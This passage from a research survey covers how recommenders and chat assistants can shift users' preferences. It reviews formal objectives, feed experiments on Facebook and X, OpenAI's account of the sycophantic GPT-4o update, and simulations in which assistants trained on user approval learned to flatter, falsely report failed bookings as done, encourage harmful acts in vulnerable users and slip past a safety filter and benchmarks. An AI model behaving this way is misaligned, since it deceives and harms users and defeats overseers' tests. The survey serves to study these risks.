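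A system with a longer horizon has more to gain from such influence. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases in which the person has two possible states, the results of actions are not random, and the person cannot change back. If the average reward per step is higher after the change than under any policy that avoids it, making the change is always optimal over a long enough horizon. A smaller gain only means that the horizon must be longer. For example, a change that loses 100 units of reward once and then adds 0.1 per step makes up the loss after 1,000 steps.

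### Holding people to their first preferences

One remedy is to score every step by the preferences the person had at the start. A system that uses sceptical Bob's initial values throughout will not steer him towards new views, because changing his views cannot raise its score.

It works less well if Bob is already a believer when the system learns his values. The system then shows him conspiracy content at every step. If he begins to doubt the theories for some other reason, the system ignores his new wishes and tries to convert him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his values every month would not necessarily help, because if the system has kept Bob a believer, he will say each time that he wants to remain one. In a more plausible case, a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a user, Charlie, while he endorses an unhealthy way of thinking, and keeps encouraging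 it when he would otherwise have started to question it.

Scoring by initial preferences can even push people away from those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He is not pursuing this ambition, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it. An assistant that scores everything by his original ambition will turn him into a poet and keep him one, although he now gives each step a score of −10.

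### Shortening the horizon

A recommender that considers only the next step's reward won't convert the sceptical Bob, because the immediate reward of −100 is worse than doing nothing. A short horizon also prevents a system from learning any form of influence that takes more steps than its training covers.

But some influence, such as clickbait, raises engagement immediately. Clickbait also leaves people disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers engagement later. A myopic system chooses it anyway because its objective leaves out the later loss. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a horizon long enough to include that loss may also be long enough for a system to learn to build habits in users.

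There may be no single safe horizon, even for one kind of influence. In one of the paper's examples, influencing someone gives a reward of -10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on as the effect wears off, eventually becoming negative. Leaving them alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influence is worse than leaving them alone for horizons of up to 5 steps, better from 6 to 15, and worse again from 16. A designer who tested horizons of 5 and 20 steps would find no problem at either, but could still create one by choosing 10.

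It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes, because software that makes no plan can still improve long-run results. In 2016, YouTube predicted how long the viewer's whole session would last after each candidate video, and picked the video with the highest prediction. The company then recorded what happened under the new choices, retrained the predictor and picked again. Each retraining estimates the long-run result of the current policy, and each new round of choices improves on that policy. These are the two alternating steps of policy iteration, a standard method of reinforcement learning. If the predictions are accurate enough, the process ends with the same policy as a system that planned for the whole session.

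Carroll and colleagues add that accurate long-term predictions are hard to get, that users and catalogues keep changing, and that later stages of a real recommender reorder the results, all of which may weaken the effect. Even so, working out a recommender's horizon requires knowing both what period its predictions cover and how it uses them.

### Predicting a shift before it happens

Before releasing a new version of a recommender, a company could predict how it would change users, instead of restricting how far ahead the recommender looks. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues tested a way to make such predictions. They used simulated users because researchers cannot observe real people's preferences and so could not have checked the predictions against them.

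The method learns how preferences move from ordinary logs of slates and choices:

1. A neural network reads a user's history and outputs a probability for each set of preferences the user might have next.
2. A choice model, here the logit, combines those preferences with the next slate to give a probability for each item.
3. Training compares these probabilities with the item the user actually chose and adjusts the network.

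To test a new recommender, the software gets a slate from it, draws a simulated choice from the model, adds both to the history and repeats. The network has to generalise to slates that no earlier system produced, so the logs should come from a variety of recommenders. The researchers also have to assume the choice model, because the logs alone cannot separate what people want from how they choose. When they deliberately used a somewhat wrong choice model, the estimates were nearly as good as those from a calculation that used the true rules. A worse choice model also predicted choices less accurately, so a company could see from its own data that something was wrong.

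A predicted shift may be good or bad. Instead of defining bad shifts, the researchers named some "safe shifts" that they were fairly willing to trust, and treated large departures from them as a reason to investigate. One safe shift was no change from the user's initial preferences. The other was the "natural" shift, ideally the way preferences would develop if a person could see everything in the catalogue and had full control over how their tastes changed. Nobody can collect data from such a person, so the researchers approximated the natural shift with the preferences users would develop if a recommender showed them random slates.

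They measured the distance between the predicted shift and a safe one as

D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

Here xₜ is the item the user picks at step t under the new recommender, uₜ describes their preferences then, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ describes the preferences they would have had under the safe shift. E is the average over possible outcomes. Suppose a user has preferences of (3, 0.5), would have had (2, 0.5) under the safe shift, and picks a joinery video with the vector (1, 0). The video is worth 3 to them instead of 2, so it adds 1 to the distance. The formula measures how much of a user's present satisfaction depends on the shift.

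It can miss changes in a taste that the recommender no longer serves. If the recommender shows only joinery while the user's liking for comedy falls from 0.5 to 0, the distance stays the same, because none of the items the user picks contains any comedy.

### What happened to the simulated users

In the simulation, a user's taste was a direction on a circle, and every user started near 130°. Users picked items according to the logit model. They also shifted their preferences towards tastes they expected the recommender to satisfy, while giving some weight to their current tastes. The researchers adapted this behaviour from an economic theory of how people choose their preferences. The researchers made users' choices most predictable near 80° and 270°, which gave a recommender an incentive to move users there. The network learned from 7,500 histories of ten steps each.

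The researchers then compared recommenders that maximised engagement alone with "penalised" ones. The penalised recommenders earned points for each chosen item according to the user's current preferences, their initial preferences and their natural preferences, with equal weight on each. Averages over 1,000 simulated histories were as follows:

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
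|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Far-sighted, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The far-sighted recommender moved users' preferences far from where they started and concentrated them in one small region. It produced the most engagement, but the items users chose had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. The myopic recommender concentrated preferences in the same way, but much less strongly. On the sum of the three scores, the far-sighted recommender was 35% worse than the myopic one, which was 40% worse than the penalised far-sighted one.

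The 35% result is the stronger one, because neither system in that comparison had trained on the sum, yet the sum ranked them in the order that the plots of users' preferences suggested. Engagement ranked them in the opposite order. The penalised system had trained to maximise the same sum that the researchers used to judge it, so its high score mainly shows that the training worked. It also produced 30% less engagement than the unpenalised far-sighted system, a loss that a company might not accept.

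These figures come from recommenders that were trained directly on the simulated users and scored using the true rules of those users' behaviour. A company would have only the learned model. When the researchers trained recommenders inside that model and then tested them on the simulated users, the penalised one scored 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36. The learned model's estimates of these scores were 15.15 and 7.17. The estimates ranked the two correctly, but the harmful recommender's was more than twice its true score, so it would be safer to use the learned model for comparing recommenders than for deciding whether one is good enough to release.

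Carroll and colleagues say they set up the simulation so that a far-sighted system would act on its incentive, and that real users' preferences probably change in more complicated ways. The simulation shows that the method can work in principle, but not how often real recommenders have this effect.

The natural baseline also favours some tastes over others. Under random slates, users' tastes drifted towards the opposite side of the circle from where the trained recommenders took them. A penalty based on this drift rewards the system for serving the tastes that random slates would produce, and it is not obvious why those are preferable. The other baseline alone would reward a system for keeping people's tastes exactly as they are. The researchers combined the two partly to hedge against the faults of each, and accepted that the result would also penalise some harmless changes.

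### Eight objectives

Perhaps these remedies fail because each is a patch on an objective that ignores changing preferences. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues therefore compared eight objectives for a DR-MDP. Each is a different answer to the question of whose values should score a step. The table shows what each does to Bob, who starts as a sceptic, and to Derek, who starts with his ambition, assuming a horizon of at least three steps:

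| Objective | Values that score each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's values at that step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | Their values at the end | Converts him | Makes him a poet |
| Initial reward | Their values at the start | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Natural-shift reward | The values they would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
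| Constrained real-time reward | Their values at that step, but the system may not alter how those values develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | Their values at that step, with no later steps counted | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Privileged reward | One set of values that the designer picks | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | All the values they could come to have | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

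Carroll and colleagues consider recommenders that use reinforcement learning closest to real-time reward, and the usual training of chat assistants, in which people compare answers after reading them, closest to final reward. Final reward gives a system the most freedom to influence people because it ignores the values they held beforehand. Under this objective, converting Bob is worthwhile even with a single step.

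Natural-shift reward resembles the 2022 method. It avoids freezing Bob's values, because they may still change as they would have anyway. But a system with this objective pursues whatever a person's natural values favour, which in Derek's case is poetry.

Privileged reward works if the designer picks the right values. Picking each man's original values protects Bob and makes Derek a poet, while picking the later values does the reverse. A designer could instead aim for what the person would want with full information and unlimited time to think, but nobody can observe those values because no one is in that state.

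Only two of the eight leave both men alone. Constrained real-time reward does so by ruling out any policy that changes how a person's values develop. ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues introduce, allows influence if everyone the person might become agrees that it is no worse than inaction. For every possible θ, the policy must satisfy

expected reward of the policy, judged by θ ≥ expected reward of doing nothing, judged by θ

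Among the policies that pass the unambiguous desirability (UD) test, the system picks one so that no other passing policy is better for some θ without being worse for another. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor's undecided self, cook self and teacher self would all prefer either job to staying undecided, so the system may encourage one of the jobs.

This kind of agreement is rare. Carroll and colleagues worked through five examples with all eight objectives. Under ParetoUD, the AI did nothing or kept to the default in four of them, and under the constrained objective it did so in all five. In one example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and wants the trainer to nudge her in future, even when she is tired. Both objectives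 leave her on the sofa, ParetoUD because the tired Diana objects, and the constrained objective because a nudge would change how her values develop, whether or not she objects.

All eight objectives therefore either permit influence that many people would reject or rule out most influence, including influence that many would welcome. An objective that counts the values a person acquires along the way rewards the system for producing values that are easy to satisfy. An objective that counts only the original or natural values removes that incentive, but the system may still lock those values in or change the person to satisfy them. If every possible version of the person must agree to an action, a single objection blocks it.

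Carroll and colleagues have not proved that objectives other than the eight they considered would also fail, and they describe their verdicts on the examples as judgements. For instance, Derek did want to be a poet, and someone who values achievement over happiness might approve of the result.

The paper's more general argument rests on the similarity between Bob and Diana. Both object to being influenced at first and approve of it afterwards. In the model, their cases have the same actions, transitions and scores. If we think it is wrong to convert Bob and right to nudge Diana, no formula that uses only this information can give both answers. The difference has to come from something the model leaves out, such as the fact that exercise is good for Diana.

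Carroll and colleagues say that adding the missing information to the model is practical for a single example but not for a social network, where the system influences people's hobbies, travel plans and politics all at once. They add that even a designer who cared only about users' welfare would face these problems, and that real companies have other interests as well.

### When people want to be changed

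People pay teachers, therapists and personal trainers to change them, so banning AI systems from influencing people would also rule out much of what people want from those systems. A limit on influence has to distinguish changes like these from what happened to Bob.

One possible test is whether the person consented in advance. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Her advance consent doesn't settle which request the assistant should follow, because the earlier one might have been more considered, or she might have decided since then that the rule was too strict. Requiring advance consent would also exclude discoveries such as the woodworker's taste for joinery, which nobody could have asked for beforehand.

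Relying on approval afterwards fails for the opposite reason, because Bob approves of his conversion once he believes. A system that aimed for later approval could get it by changing the person so that they approve.

Kanwal and Tran propose to limit the process of change instead of judging it by a single set of preferences. In their framework, a system tries to improve a person's well-being, subject to five constraints that they call meta-preferences. A meta-preference concerns how a system may change someone, where an ordinary preference concerns what it should give them. The constraints are:

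- **Inner coherence.** The system should not set a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values against each other. A feed that someone cannot stop watching, and that keeps them from the people they care about, would fail.
- **Reflective endorsement.** At the end of the period, the person should not look back and wish that it had gone differently in some way that was readily available.
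- **Bounded influence.** There should be limits on how far, and how fast, the system moves someone's preferences away from where they would otherwise have gone.
- **Epistemic integrity.** The system should not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape someone's preferences.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure the system is of what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

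These constraints can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. Bob's conversion gives him false beliefs, so epistemic integrity rules it out even though he endorses it afterwards. Nudging Diana doesn't mislead her, and she endorses it too. Kanwal and Tran can draw this distinction because their model records beliefs separately from preferences, whereas a DR-MDP combines the two in θ. The separation helps only if someone can judge which beliefs are false. Kanwal and Tran restrict the epistemic integrity constraint to factual errors, exclude moral disagreements, and advise caution where the evidence is limited.

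Many changes involve no factual error. A recommender could slowly turn someone who enjoys an occasional football match into someone who watches six hours a day and is happy about it. Epistemic integrity has no objection to this and reflective endorsement may not either. Inner coherence would object only if the habit conflicted with something else the person valued. The decision may then depend on bounded influence, which Kanwal and Tran define using a comparison policy π₀:

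Δₜ = d(average θₜ under the system, average θₜ under π₀)

Here d measures distance. The sum of Δₜ over the whole period must not exceed a budget B, and no single Δₜ may exceed a limit δ. The budget stops a system from changing someone a lot through many steps that each look harmless.

Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave B, δ, d and π₀ open. They suggest that π₀ for a tutoring system could be a human tutor, because comparing the system with no teaching at all would count everything a pupil learned to value as suspicious influence. They also acknowledge that a comparison with no intervention is unsuitable when someone is already on a harmful course, such as addiction. The football viewer's change would be allowed only if B were large enough, and the framework doesn't specify how large B should be.

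Comparing averages can also miss changes that cancel out. If a system pushes half its users towards one political extreme and half towards the other, the average preference may not move, and Δₜ will then be zero. To detect the effect, a company would have to calculate the distance separately for each user or compare how widely preferences spread.

Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD because it would often recommend inaction, and they regard influence as natural and unavoidable. Their own constraints are less restrictive mainly because the tolerances can be loosened. They have not tested the framework on real or simulated users. So far, its practical use is to show designers which decisions they are making. A company that trains a recommender on engagement alone has in effect set B to infinity, perhaps without discussing it.

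Any limit on the process also needs evidence about why someone's preferences changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose answers to moral questions shift over time. An AI system should probably keep to someone's earlier answers if the later ones differ because the person no longer weighs all the information, but it should follow the later ones if they differ because the person has worked out what they think. The paper suggests giving different weights to older and newer answers when the change is legitimate, and using training methods that tolerate noise when the answers merely fluctuate. Choosing between these approaches requires knowing why the answers changed, which the answers alone may not reveal.

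Recommender logs have the same limitation. They can show that a viewer moved from joinery to comedy, but the clicks would look the same if a friend had recommended a comedian, if the viewer had grown tired of joinery, or if the feed had stopped offering it. Randomly showing some users different recommendations would help separate the feed's effect from the others, but it wouldn't show whether the viewer minded the change.

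Comparing users becomes harder when they influence each other. A user who receives random slates still talks to friends whose feeds the recommender chose. The user's tastes may shift with those friends' tastes, which would make the measured difference between the two groups smaller than the recommender's full effect. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers not one person but a whole population, whose values also change through cultural drift, new generations and sudden changes in circumstances. It examines how the strength of alignment interacts with these changes, social network structure and differences between people.

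## What experiments on deployed recommenders and chat assistants show

A recommender can change what people see (exposure), what they do (behaviour), what they think or feel about something (attitudes) and how they value possible outcomes (preferences). Evidence that one of these has changed doesn't show that the others have. If a user clicks on more comedy when the feed offers more of it, their behaviour has changed, but their attitudes and preferences may not have. To test for a change in preferences, researchers would have to offer the user and a comparison group the same mix of videos afterwards and compare their choices.

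Most field experiments on feeds have measured exposure, behaviour and attitudes, usually towards American politics. Many study affective polarization, or hostility towards supporters of the other party. They usually measure this with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

### Changing the feed

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta on a series of experiments on Facebook and Instagram. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes one that gave some consenting users a feed with the newest posts first instead of the usual ranked feed. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. But their political knowledge, polarization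 and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

For three months, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut what people saw on Facebook from politically like-minded friends, groups and pages by about a third (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*). Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that none of eight attitude measures changed detectably. Another team removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds, which reduced the political news they saw but had no detectable effect on polarization.

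Meta was also changing the ranked feed while these studies ran. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that the company introduced 63 temporary emergency measures around the election, some of which made untrustworthy news less visible. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using different data, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment. The ranked feed may therefore have looked better in this comparison than it would have at other times. This mainly weakens the finding about exposure, and does not show that attitudes would have changed in an ordinary year.

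Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, studied video recommendations without a platform's help. They built a site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage, and recruited 8,883 people for four experiments. In three of them, participants started with one video and then chose up to four more, each from a list of four. Some participants got lists in which two videos agreed with the one they had just watched and two disagreed, while others got lists in which three agreed and one disagreed. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

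The slanted lists changed what people watched but barely changed their opinions. Compared with people of the same politics who had balanced lists, liberals chose 6 percentage points more liberal videos and conservatives chose 12 points fewer. The two significant effects on policy attitudes were 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and both came from one of the three experiments. A fourth experiment, which assigned some people increasingly extreme videos, also gave little support to the idea that recommendations radicalise viewers.

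However, the difference between the two kinds of list was small, since 6 to 12 percentage points over four choices is about a quarter to half of one video per person. The first video, which the researchers assigned, had a clearer effect on people with moderate views. The experiment could therefore detect a change in opinion, but it does not show what a slanted recommender would do over months. Liu and colleagues also say they cannot rule out effects on small, vulnerable groups.

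Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, a study later published in *Science*, changed how much hostile political content participants saw on X. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile. The software moved hostile posts far down the feed in one experiment and added more of them in a parallel experiment.

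The study lasted ten days, with the feed unaltered for the first three, and 1,256 people completed it. Those who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). The intervals are wide, so the true effects could be close to zero or about twice the estimates, but it is reassuring that the two experiments moved people in opposite directions. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while scrolling, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. Neither change to the feed significantly affected time spent, likes or reposts.

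### Switching an algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the company's own ranking. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand. The researchers could therefore compare the effect of switching the algorithm on with the effect of switching it off:

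| | Began chronological, stayed | Began chronological, switched | Began algorithmic, stayed | Began algorithmic, switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considers investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Does not view Ukraine's president positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved an index of political opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Switching it off had no significant effect. Neither change affected party allegiance or affective polarization.

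The accounts people followed help explain the difference. The algorithm showed fewer posts from news organisations and more from political activists, and some users began to follow conservative activists. When people switch to the chronological feed, they still follow those accounts. At the end of the study, Gauthier and colleagues looked at what people's chronological feeds would contain. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for those who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithmic feed than for those who had not.

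This is also the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring a change in preference, because people who follow an account keep following it after the ranking that prompted them is gone, unless they choose to stop. The participants also ranked policy issues by importance, and those who switched to the algorithm gave higher priority to issues such as crime and immigration. But they may have come to believe that crime was rising, without valuing safety any more than before.

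Gauthier and colleagues did not randomly assign the feed people used before the study. People who turn off the default may care more about controlling what they see, and may respond differently to an algorithm. Reweighting the groups to match on age, education and similar traits did not remove the difference, but this reweighting cannot account for personality.

### Five alternative rankings

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer experiment with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension gave each person either the normal feeds or one of five alternatives. Two alternatives ranked posts and comments higher if they had qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also ranked insults and outrage lower. A third added news from 95 credible sources with varied politics. A fourth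 replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. The fifth showed posts that contradicted stereotypes about the two parties.

Together, the five alternatives reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, which would move someone from the 50th percentile to the 51st. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own side. The version that added news and the version that raised constructive posts while lowering hostile ones were the most effective, each reducing the index by a little over 0.04 standard deviations.

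The pooled result was significant at the 5% level, but it was one of ten main outcomes. With ten independent outcomes and no real effects, at least one would reach that level by chance about 40% of the time. The result is more believable because Piccardi and colleagues had found an effect of similar size with a different method, and because all five alternatives moved the index in the same direction.

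Participants spent 0.37 minutes less per day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. So a less polarizing feed does not necessarily reduce use, at least on X. But participants reported slightly worse experiences on social media, mainly those who received extra news or posts that contradicted stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news is unpleasant, people dislike having their assumptions challenged, and the new posts may have displaced some that users valued.

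### Why the results differ

The chronological feed in the 2020 experiments changed several things at once. On Facebook, it reduced uncivil posts but increased untrustworthy ones, which could have affected people's attitudes in opposite directions. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the kind of post they expected to cause hostility, and they chose participants who saw a lot of politics. Political and social issues made up 32% of the posts those participants saw, whereas Iyer reports that links to political news were only 3.9% of what American adults saw on Facebook. The two figures use different definitions, but a change to political posts probably has less effect on people who see few of them.

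The X experiment gives another reason. Guess and colleagues switched an algorithm off for people who had already used it, perhaps for years. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect when they switched off X's algorithm. This kind of test can miss effects that persist after the algorithm is switched off.

The choice of outcome also matters. Views on a current investigation seem easier to change than party loyalty, so a study that measures only loyalty may miss an effect. But Piccardi and colleagues changed affective polarization within a week. Their intervention targeted posts hostile to the other party, and their main survey question was how people felt about that party.

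All these effects are small, and most of the experiments changed only a few people's feeds, so the participants' friends and the politicians and journalists they followed still had reasons to write for the old ranking. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a whole platform changed, because people who see less hostility may share less of it and authors would adjust to what the new ranking promotes. That is plausible, but an experiment that randomises individuals cannot test it.

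None of these experiments shows that a recommender changed people because doing so increased their later engagement, as in the models of Bob and the conspiracy videos. X's algorithm might favour conservative activists because their posts get immediate responses, or because of company decisions. To test for an incentive to change people, researchers would need to compare systems optimised over different time horizons, which outsiders can't do with a browser extension.

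### Chat assistants trained on approval

A feed learns mostly from clicks, but a chat assistant can learn from a more deliberate signal, the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that users give its answers. OpenAI used this signal in training an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

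OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains a model by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, made changes to memory and used fresher training data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

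An invented example shows how a modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of 20%, the candid answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. The preferred answer switches when the weight passes one third.

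OpenAI's tests before the release did not reveal the problem. Its standard evaluations of behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and released the model because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, reproduced in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

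This is a company's early assessment of its own mistake. It gives no figures and does not separate the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes, as an experiment can. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the simulated users rated the assistant's replies, and the researchers trained it to produce more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst. The next round used the newly trained version.

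The assistant learned different harmful behaviour in each of four settings:

- In conversations that resembled therapy, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence.
- When a flight booking failed, it told the user that it had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the risks.
- When users asked political questions, it agreed strongly with whatever they seemed to believe.

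These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. They also appeared in models from Google's Gemma-2 family, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

The users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward bad answers. They acknowledge that the third setting was unrealistic, because users who took the harmful action always enjoyed it. The experiment therefore shows what training on approval can produce if some people respond in these ways, but not how often this happens in commercial assistants. Williams and colleagues did not test real users, partly because the tests could harm them. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead real people about whether answers were correct.

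### Approval is not benefit

The Twitter audit showed that engagement can be a poor guide to what people want. The GPT-4o update shows that a thumbs-up can also mislead, although it seems like a better signal than a click because the person has stopped to judge the answer. One reason is that users can't always see what happened. In the false booking, the user could see the assistant's message but not the error from the booking software, so they approved of a booking that had not gone through. Feedback is most reliable when the person can see the result and knows what they wanted, as T15 does when he reads a decoded sentence.

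The feed experiments show that people can also dislike something that helps. Two of the rankings that Stray and colleagues tested made users' experience worse, and one of these was among the two that clearly reduced polarization. A company that trained on satisfaction alone might have rejected that ranking. But lower polarization may benefit society more than it benefits the user, so users who disliked the ranking weren't necessarily misjudging their own interests.

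Unlike a feed, an assistant can resolve some of this by asking what the person hopes to achieve and explaining an unwelcome answer. The interviews that helped people describe a Bluesky feed suggest that asking can help. Explanation is less dependable. When Williams and colleagues let their trained models write out their reasoning before replying, the reasoning usually presented harmful advice as good for the user. A persuasive explanation could make bad advice harder to recognize.

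### The system changes its own data

On X, the algorithm led people to follow new accounts, whose posts then made up more of what they saw. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, each version of the assistant produced the conversations used to train the next. Once a few flattering answers had earned high ratings, the model produced more of them, so the next round of training data contained more flattery to reward.

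OpenAI could break this loop by restoring the old version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours, whereas X users' opinions stayed about the same after seven weeks without the algorithm. The comparison is not quite fair, because OpenAI restored a model while Gauthier and colleagues measured people. In its account, OpenAI does not say whether people who had used the flattering version behaved differently afterwards. OpenAI also found that an assistant's memory of a user can make flattery worse in some cases, so restoring a model may not remove every trace of earlier conversations.

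A recommender can only choose from existing items, but an assistant writes its own responses and can search for wording that gets past a safeguard. Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned instead to talk people out of travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather. That is harder for a filter to catch because a good travel agent might say the same thing.

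Mixing in standard safety training did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up as much as three-quarters of the data. It did improve the model's scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language, so a company relying on those scores would have concluded that the training had worked.

Assistants may also act over many steps before anyone rates the result, which in theory increases the reward they can get by influencing someone. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and they saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. Their main results therefore concern tricks that work almost immediately. Slow influence, in which an assistant gradually makes a user easier to please, remains a prediction.

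### A strong prior can replace the user's voice

Unlike a speech BMI, a chat assistant receives the user's exact words, so it has less need to replace an unusual sentence with a common one. But it still has to infer what the person means and needs, and what it infers about the person can determine the answer.

Williams and colleagues showed this by giving a trained model two nearly identical requests for advice that differed only in how they described the user's character. The model gave appropriate advice to the independent user and harmful encouragement to the gullible one. In that sense, it gave more weight to an assumption about the type of person than to the request itself. OpenAI's update and the political questions show a different failure, in which the assistant gives too much weight to the user's apparent opinion. This amplifies what the user expresses, whereas a BMI with a strong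 prior makes it more typical.

So this lesson carries over only in part. It would apply more directly to an assistant that drafts messages for people to send under their own names, but neither OpenAI's account nor the simulations covered that. Unlike many BMI users, people using a chat assistant can type "that isn't what I meant" without relying on a noisy decoder. But the assistant may not respond well. When the researchers confronted their trained model about treating users differently, it tended either to refuse to continue or to admit to it without backing down.

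### Averages hide the people who are easiest to influence

Most people who ask a chatbot for personal advice would probably not reward it for encouraging them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of the simulated users open to this kind of influence. The assistant learned to recognise these users from hints in their background and encouraged their harmful wishes, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It learned this even when the background did not say that these users were gullible.

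Some invented ratings show why training has this result, and why it is hard to notice. Out of 100 users, 98 rate a responsible answer 1 and a harmful one 0. The other two rate them 0.2 and 1:

| What the assistant does | Average rating | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers everyone responsibly | 0.984 | 0 in 100 |
| Gives everyone harmful answers | 0.020 | 100 in 100 |
| Gives harmful answers only to the two | 1.000 | 2 in 100 |

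The last policy scores best on this measure, so training will favour it if the assistant can tell the users apart. The company would see its average rating rise by less than two points out of 100. If it read 20 conversations at random, it would have about a 67% chance of finding nothing wrong.

Public tests would be unlikely to detect the behaviour, because their questions may not include the hints that trigger it. When 2% of users were open to influence, the trained model scored no worse than the original on tests for flattery and toxic language. After the April update to GPT-4o flattered users generally, OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block a release over its behaviour even if user trials look good. Those steps might have caught the April update, but they would be less likely to catch an assistant that flatters only 2% of users.

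Evidence that feeds have such uneven effects is weaker. The political changes that Gauthier and colleagues found seem to have occurred mostly among Republicans and independents, but their sample was too small to compare groups reliably. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups they had planned to compare. A feed can also learn who responds to what, but it has to infer this from clicks, while people tell an assistant directly about their loneliness or addiction.

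An assistant could use the same information to be more careful with those people. To check which it does, a developer can send it pairs of requests that differ only in what they reveal about the user, and compare the answers. Outsiders can run this test too, but they have to guess which details matter, whereas the developer can search the model's training conversations for the users whose approval it learned to win.
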